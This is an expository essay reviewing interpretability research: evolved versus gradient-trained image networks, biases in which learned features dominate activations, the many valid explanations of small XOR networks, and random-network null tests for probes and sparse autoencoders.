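### Two networks that draw the same skull

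*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of one pixel, given as two coordinates and the distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running a network on every position produces an image that completely records its behaviour.

The same method works for a single hidden neuron. A researcher records its activation at every position and turns the values into colours, so a neuron active only on the left produces a picture with a bright left half. Nobody can do this for a language model because it has too many possible inputs.

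One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images and let them pick the ones they liked. NEAT, an algorithm that the paper's co-author Stanley had helped to invent, then randomly changed the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue. They had no fixed target, but over many generations they found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

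To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that computes the same function. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to copy the picture. After 100,000 steps, the network drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular, fine-grained patterns that look little like a skull. None of its 12 hidden layers seems to represent the face as symmetric, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

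Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for the left side of the skull and another for the right. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, for example, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism that researchers can change without disturbing the rest. According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.

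A messy appearance might not matter, so Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. One weight in the evolved skull network changes how wide the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. A weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Varying weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The paper shows only selected examples, but Kumar and colleagues published the full set for these three images.

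Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this difference but reports no experiments. Training on observed data does little to make a network keep its mechanisms separate, so networks can fit the same data and still respond differently when someone edits their parts.

The trained network might still be well organised, since a rotation of the activations can hide a simple structure from anyone looking at single neurons. Kumar and colleagues first plotted the principal components of each layer, which looked slightly more orderly than the neurons but far less orderly than the evolved network. They then changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on any choice of rotation. These changes still altered the evolved network's picture in meaningful ways but destroyed the structure of the trained network's picture. Networks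 that used only ReLU were disorganised too, so the unusual mix of activation functions in the Picbreeder networks was not the cause.

### Representational optimism and its critics

Kumar and colleagues define representational optimism as the hope that good representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power. They think many researchers hold this view without stating it. They worry mainly that fractured networks will generalise poorly and be hard to build on.

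The view also matters for faithfulness, because if good performance guaranteed good organisation, researchers could expect a network that draws a symmetric skull to contain something that stands for symmetry. Someone who saw only the trained network's output might explain that it works out one side of the skull and mirrors it. That explanation would be false, even though it is plausible and would predict nearly every pixel.

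A fractured network can still have a faithful explanation. Kumar and colleagues could see what every neuron in the trained network did, but they had no short description of how the neurons worked together. A researcher under pressure to provide one might well give the mirror story.

The most obvious objection is that copying one picture is a very small task. A single skull gives a network no evidence that skulls in general are symmetric, and handling the two sides separately is a good way to copy one image. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, but they did not test this.

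The evolved network used for comparison is also unusual. It produced the target image, so an organised solution was certain to exist, which is not true of most tasks. Picbreeder's visitors also chose images according to human tastes. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before anything looked like a skull, and later versions inherited it. Kumar and colleagues agree that this order of discovery was probably important. They present Picbreeder as a point of comparison, not as a better way to train networks.

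They also don't blame gradient descent alone. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing images along the way. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests the fixed target was at least part of the problem.

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more symmetric representations under some conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Some of its neurons became symmetric. They also pruned densely connected networks by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer,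 more symmetric patterns, while other ways of pruning to the same size did not produce this improvement.

Depth also mattered. Do and colleagues changed each weight in turn and asked a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images) whether the picture still showed the same object. For each image, the share of weights that passed this test peaked at one depth and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks. The score is crude, because a network could do well just by being insensitive to small changes. But the result suggests that the messiness of a network's representation depends on its design as well as its training.

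Lehman and Stanley, two co-authors of the 2025 paper, have since helped to develop a training method that encourages order. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small helper network alongside the main one. The helper squeezes the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to rebuild them, and the main network pays a penalty for the helper's errors:

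$$\text{total loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{rebuilding error}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. In most versions, the helper learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the penalty would put less pressure on the main network to change them.

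With this penalty, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetric neurons, though not from every random starting point. The best examples drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. These results make it less likely that organised representations require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, which Kumar and colleagues had suggested might be necessary.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried the penalty on small transformers learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they get new ones right, and researchers call the late improvement "grokking". With weight decay alone, the networks took a median of 98,000 steps to grok. Adding the penalty reduced the median to between 8,000 and 48,000, depending on the version. This is some evidence that organisation affects learning,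 but a helper with fixed random weights also sped up two of the four versions more than twofold. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any pressure to compress, whether or not the helper has learned what regular patterns look like.

### Two properties learned equally well

Kumar and colleagues judged organisation largely by eye. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured something narrower, which was how much of a network's activity each known property takes up. They gave a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained it to report two properties through separate outputs:

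$$\text{easy} = A, \qquad \text{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy property is the value of one input. The hard one is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. By the end of training, the network predicted both properties perfectly on new examples.

They then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes both answers in the same way. For each property, they predicted the activations from its value alone and calculated how much of the variance this explained. Lampinen and colleagues later reported that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard property about 5%.

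The network did use the weak signal. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without the hard property, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. This flipped the network's answer about the hard property without affecting its answer about the easy one, except when the change was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy property but required a larger change. Even without anyone altering the weights, the assumption that a signal's strength tracks its importance was off by a factor of about ten in this network.

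Learning order explains some of the gap. The network learns the easy property almost at once, and the variance that property accounts for keeps growing long afterward, especially while performance on the hard property is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still accounted for more variance.

The rest has to do with how many ways there are to encode each property. The simplest nonlinear case is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A pair of neurons can encode it in at least two ways:

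| Inputs $X, Y$ | Neurons hold "$X$ or $Y$" and "$X$ and $Y$" | Neurons hold "only $X$" and "only $Y$" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The next layer can compute XOR by subtracting the second neuron from the first in the middle column, or by adding the two neurons in the right-hand column. But no formula converts either encoding into the other, because each loses a distinction that the other keeps: the middle column has the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the right-hand column has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

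If the four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either encoding, even though the neurons do nothing but compute XOR. The rest comes from differences between inputs that share the same answer. To include this variance, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the exact pattern of the inputs that determine the hard property. The gap between the two properties stayed large if the network had learned them together. If it had learned the hard one first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard property explained slightly more variance.

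A researcher who didn't already know about the hard property could easily miss it. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy property but at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard property. Adding more easy properties to the task pushed the hard one into later components. An SAE could lose the hard property entirely and still explain about 95% of the variance.

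Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of properties, with several networks for each pair, and compared their similarity structures. Two networks that computed the same hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. In another comparison, a network trained on an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy property.

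The imbalance can also affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same activations to predict a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So the strength of a signal is weak evidence of whether the original network uses it, but it may help predict which signals later training will teach a network to use.

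Small weights make a signal's strength depend on its importance in simple linear networks, but weight decay did not generally remove the bias in these nonlinear networks. Transformers and image networks showed similar imbalances. The bias also depended on other factors, including how common a property was in the training data and how early a transformer had to output it.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict. ResNets, a common design of image network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. When the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values, they favoured colour and texture over shape. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, eventually developed a slight bias towards the hard property. Researchers therefore can't correct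 for the bias by assuming that every complex property is stronger than it looks.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

In both sets of experiments so far, researchers knew what to look for. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations an exhaustive search would find. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. A method's explanation is identifiable if no other explanation can meet the method's criteria.

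Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then applied the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability to it. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

Researchers using the circuit-first strategy tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. They then interpreted each of these by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron and checking that the gates matched the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

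The algorithm-first strategy was tested on just two algorithms. Interchange interventions revealed 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. These maps only sort the activations of small groups of neurons into 0s and 1s, whereas the theorem about alignment maps relied on extremely complicated ones. Restricting the maps to simple ones therefore does not guarantee a single answer.

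The numbers are large partly because activations take graded values, while logic gates output only 0 or 1. In a similar network, one neuron has a low value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when both are 0 and a high value when they differ. If a researcher counts only the high value as 1, this neuron computes XOR and the output copies it. If the researcher also counts the middle value as 1, the neuron means "the inputs are not both 1", and the output needs the neuron beside it to compute XOR. Both accounts of where the network computes XOR fit.

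Other interpretations hardly differ. Two of the 24 listed for that circuit disagree only about what the output would be if both neurons in the preceding layer were 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. The circuit search also counts a circuit as new if it only adds a harmless connection to another circuit. Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible, but they count two explanations as incompatible even if both describe the same algorithm in different places. The totals therefore exaggerate how many substantially different explanations a researcher would have to choose between, although the disagreement about where the answer first appears is real.

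Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR in that network and found that only four had a valid mapping. The tests ruled out the other 52, but they give a researcher no way to choose among the four that passed, even though one of them might be the best account of the network.

The number of explanations increased quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons:

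| Strategy | Median explanations, 2 neurons per layer | Median explanations, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. The circuit-first numbers are also underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping.

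Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, one of which is that researchers could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. This seems reasonable for someone who wants to fix a particular behaviour, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving them, since two explanations that are equally useful for control might imply different answers.

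Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter tests than simplicity alone. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues prefer a fuller version of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network and justify each part it leaves out. They also recommend that an explanation have to pass several kinds of test.

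They concede that a unique explanation may be impossible. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If explanations of networks are like this, having several is harmless as long as they agree on what the researcher wants to know.

With XOR, researchers also can't choose between explanations by testing their predictions on new cases, which is one of the best ways to do it. The task has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, and every surviving explanation already gets all four right. A richer task would probably eliminate some of these explanations.

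### What carries over to large models

Nobody has run the skull comparison on a large language model, because nobody has a second model with the same behaviour and a known, well-organised internal structure. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for signs of fracture in models' outputs. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered both correctly. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's hand.

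This evidence is weak by Kumar and colleagues' own argument, since their main point is that a network's outputs don't show how it is organised. GPT-4 may have learned a single way of adding, or enough separate ones to hide the gaps, and they say they can't tell which. They also cite studies that looked inside networks, including one which found that a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. This is better evidence for fracture, but it concerns a network trained on one game.

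The case for imbalanced signals in larger models is stronger. Lampinen and colleagues found the imbalances in several network architectures, and they cite Fel and colleagues, who observed similar ones in ResNets trained on ordinary photographs. But Fel and colleagues also found that simpler features tended to matter more to those networks' decisions, so ranking signals by size may be less misleading on natural data than in an experiment designed to make an easy and a hard property equally important. Complex features still played some part, and a method that keeps only the strongest signals could miss them.

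Among the small networks, larger ones had more explanations, but those trained on more tasks had fewer, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger and trained on vastly more tasks, so we can't predict from these trends how many explanations it would have.

Méloux and colleagues also used slightly more realistic data, training a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't needs to show why.

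## Tests on random networks and random features

Researchers can check an explanation of a tiny XOR network against everything the network does, but they can't do this for a language model. They can instead run a null test, which applies their usual method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation the method produces can't be about something the network learned. Alignment maps failed this test when they fitted an algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models.

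### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan and did not correct for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 10,000 tests and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 500 tests will pass even when there is nothing to find.

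Interpretability researchers were running similar checks by 2018. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Méloux and colleagues, who counted the explanations for XOR, argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that such checks should be routine. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

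One simple test used the language model BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold and without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but probes are a harder problem. A random network gives each word an arbitrary activation, but it gives the same word much the same one each time. The probe can therefore learn from its labels that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. Comparing the probe with guessing won't reveal this, so Méloux and colleagues compare it with probes trained on random networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the accuracies on $B$ random ones,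 the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

They ran this test with 100 random networks on three tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer) and randomised the rest. A probe on the embeddings alone captured about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and clearly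 beat the random layers by the end. The model learns something about geography in its later layers, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would credit those layers with information the embeddings already contained.

A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, but a probe can read it about as well from a random network.

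A circuit can also pass a comparison with random networks and still be incomplete. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one containing only $B$. Either would look much better than a circuit from a random network, although each leaves out half the mechanism. To find the other half, a researcher has to intervene. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which the circuit containing only $B$ can't explain.

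### How researchers train and score an SAE

The most disputed null tests are about SAEs. An SAE's encoder turns an activation $h$ into the amounts $f_1, \dots, f_m$, and its decoder uses them to build the copy $\hat h$. In the original design, training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the amounts to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

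The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Suppose two features of a network point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both are present, so the activation is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one entry for each feature represents this with amounts of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a single entry along the diagonal, $(0.71, 0.71)$, uses an amount of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. If the two features usually occur together, training will favour the single entry, even if the network never treats the pair as a unit.

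Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method at Anthropic to a one-layer language model. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Some entries stopped activating during training, so they periodically reset these to match activations that the SAE was reproducing poorly. Many newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest amounts for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and ignores amounts below it.

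None of these objectives depends on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a feature's effect on the output can therefore serve as a later check on whether the feature is real.

A large dictionary has too many entries for people to label, so language models label them. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an early version of the procedure. GPT-4 receives five text fragments on which a feature is highly active, with the feature's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and proposes a label. GPT-3.5 then uses only the label to predict the feature's activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

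Two methods that use less compute turn this into a yes-or-no question. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. A high score on any of these tests means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the tests don't measure what, if anything, the network does with the feature.

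### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random ones:

- models as they were before any training
- models in which every weight was random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model
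- models that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else

The control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the vector did not identify the token.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled and graded 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

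The scores were similar partly because many features in the random models were active on a single token, which makes them easy to label. In a small sample published by Heap and colleagues, one feature in an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches or Asics shoes. Another, in a randomised model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model produced a plausible label for this feature, people or entities with authority over something, but the label describes nothing in the network.

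To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation across the passages where the feature is strongest. A feature active on only one token has entropy 0, and entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

This measure did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent something more abstract than particular words. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. High entropy alone doesn't show that features are abstract, because the control also had high entropy throughout, with features scattered over unrelated tokens that no label could predict. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many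 tokens and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it is the best evidence in their paper that SAEs find something learned in training.

Why should an SAE find anything tidy in a random network? One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features, $h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$, with most of the $z_i$ equal to zero. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

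$$Wh = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2) + \dots$$

The directions have changed, but the amounts, including the zeros, are the same as before. In small experiments, random networks with a ReLU layer even seemed to make their inputs easier to describe with a few features. Heap and colleagues don't know which of these effects matters more in Pythia. They also suggest that passing on the input's structure is itself a simple computation, which the SAE may be describing faithfully.

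In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers mostly saw the result as a problem with the scores. One pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already tried an SAE on a model with random weights. That SAE also had many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Its other features were active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as code. Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of these that made much sense, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. Another participant was not very surprised that SAEs find features of the data, because of an argument by Chughtai and Bushnaq.

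### Features of the activations or of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They argue that a standard SAE will probably find features of the activations, because it is trained only on the activations at one layer.

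In one of their examples, a model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will trace out some version of this curve, and an SAE will find features that represent segments of it, although the model never uses the curve. Real data contain far more regularities than any model can learn to use, so completely describing the activations might be harder than completely describing the model.

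A second example shows how a computation can leave by-products. Suppose ten ReLU neurons, $a_1$ to $a_{10}$, together approximate $x^2$:

$$x^2 \approx w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_{10} a_{10}$$

The next layer uses only this weighted sum, which is one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The variation in the other nine dimensions is left over from the calculation. An SAE or a principal component analysis won't necessarily pick out the direction that matters, but it is easy to find by looking at the next layer, because the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is $(w_1, \dots, w_{10})$. In a language model, a layer might perform thousands of such calculations with overlapping sets of neurons, and the leftover directions could still look meaningful because each would be active on related inputs.

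They also use coloured shapes, as Smith does, to argue that an SAE can find a single "red square" feature when the model uses "red" and "square" separately. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably wouldn't help, because the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the model uses, and we can't tell from the activations alone which one it uses.

Critics of the argument reply that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This should expose features that the model doesn't use, such as the curve. The test is less effective at catching a direction that is close to one of the model's own features, because changing either one has almost the same effect.

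Another reply is that an explanation is a translation, which need not divide things up exactly as the model does. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" features has still learned that the model represents colour and shape. But this would also defend using individual neurons, which contain all the same information, and researchers developed SAEs because neurons divide it up unhelpfully. The reply seems right for someone who only wants to know whether a concept is present, but it is much less convincing for someone who wants to trace the steps by which a model reached an answer, since those steps depend on the parts the model uses.

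As a remedy, Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend moving toward methods that look at more than one layer, such as transcoders, but the standard versions have some of the same problems. If a layer only rotates the points on a curve, a transcoder trained to imitate it could still learn a feature for each stretch of the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, and they don't consider their argument against studying activations conclusive.

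### SAEs with random parts

Under this argument, an SAE could still find the features of the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs do this on artificial activations with known features. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features chosen at random from a set of 3,200. They then trained four SAE designs with matching settings, 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. Nobody knows the right settings for a real model.

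When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which learns features at several levels of detail), recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in the dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

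In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that hardly ever appears adds very little to the copying error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn it. If a worrying feature of a real model were this rare, an SAE could have a high explained variance and still have no entry for it.

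The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real network. However, Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, at least when all features were equally common.

Real activations come with no list of true features, so they compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. They trained most of these on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One version had random dictionary directions that stayed fixed during training. Another had a random encoder in which only the activation thresholds changed. In a third, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

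The probing test asks how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test swaps features between words. For instance, it tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still believing that people there speak French. For BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma, the averages over three runs were:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
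|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with the best random version on each test, reporting 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. They say the random versions "match" trained SAEs, but no single random version does so on every test. Across three sets of activations and two SAE designs, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

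The version that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where training can choose $u$ freely from all the directions perpendicular to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which a random $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore point $u$ almost exactly at the feature, which gives $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 to it, whereas two unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an entry has practically no chance of lining up closely with a given feature, but it can go a good part of the way. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3, and it reduced the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

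The editing test has a serious weakness, because an edit that did nothing would still score about 0.5. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so such an edit would fail completely on the first and succeed on the second. In Llama 3 8B, one SAE with random directions captured none of the variation in the activations and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.49 for editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. These scores suggest that neither SAE could edit much. In the middle of Gemma, the SAE with random directions scored 0.55, which is close to doing nothing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72, which is fairly good.

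The probing result is harder to dismiss. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 entries, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that in a dictionary that large, some entries will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The accuracy of the best entry then reflects the size of the dictionary more than what the SAE has learned.

### Whether the features are real

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues are equally explicit about this. A test that gives similar scores to learned and random features can't show whether the learned ones are real.

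Random baselines aren't the only evidence that the metrics are weak. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. On synthetic data, one measure gave a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on that measure and one other could also get worse as SAEs trained for longer. Probing followed true quality fairly well but stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. Its accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between their entries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

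Those similarities are also evidence that SAEs partly recover real features when they exist. Heap and colleagues cite similar evidence from real networks. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. Chess may be a better test than language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single token.

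Inconsistency between training runs is a better reason to doubt SAE features than their similarity to random ones on a benchmark. If an SAE discovered the features a model really uses, training it again from a different random start should give roughly the same dictionary. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features reappeared. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity between dictionaries from separate runs was within 1.5% of the level for completely random ones. These results make it hard to believe that any one dictionary is the list of features the model really uses, although two different dictionaries could both be reasonable descriptions of the same activations.

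Bricken and colleagues' suggestion of checking features by their effect on the output avoids many of these problems. It works best with two comparisons: a random direction, to show whether a feature does anything special, and a simple supervised method, to show whether the SAE was worth training. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a causal test of this kind on 15 SAEs trained on a model of astronomical data. All 15 beat random directions of the same size, so their features carried some signal. But only two beat the simplest alternative, the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs. Changing only the random seed moved an SAE's score by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a researcher who trained just one could have reached a very different conclusion about whether SAEs work, depending on the seed.

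## Interventions in trained language models

A pattern in a network's activations can have a clear meaning without affecting the network's output, so researchers have to change the pattern to find out whether the network uses it. They disagree about which changes to trust when they have no known mechanism to check the results against.

### Reading a property and removing it

From about 2019 to 2021, researchers debated what a probe's accuracy means. One problem is that a probe can do well by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Control tasks measure this by giving each word an arbitrary label, so that "cabinet" is always 1 and "keys" is always 0, and training another probe to predict those labels. If the first probe is right about parts of speech 97% of the time and the second is right about arbitrary labels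 95% of the time, most of the first probe's success could come from memorising words.

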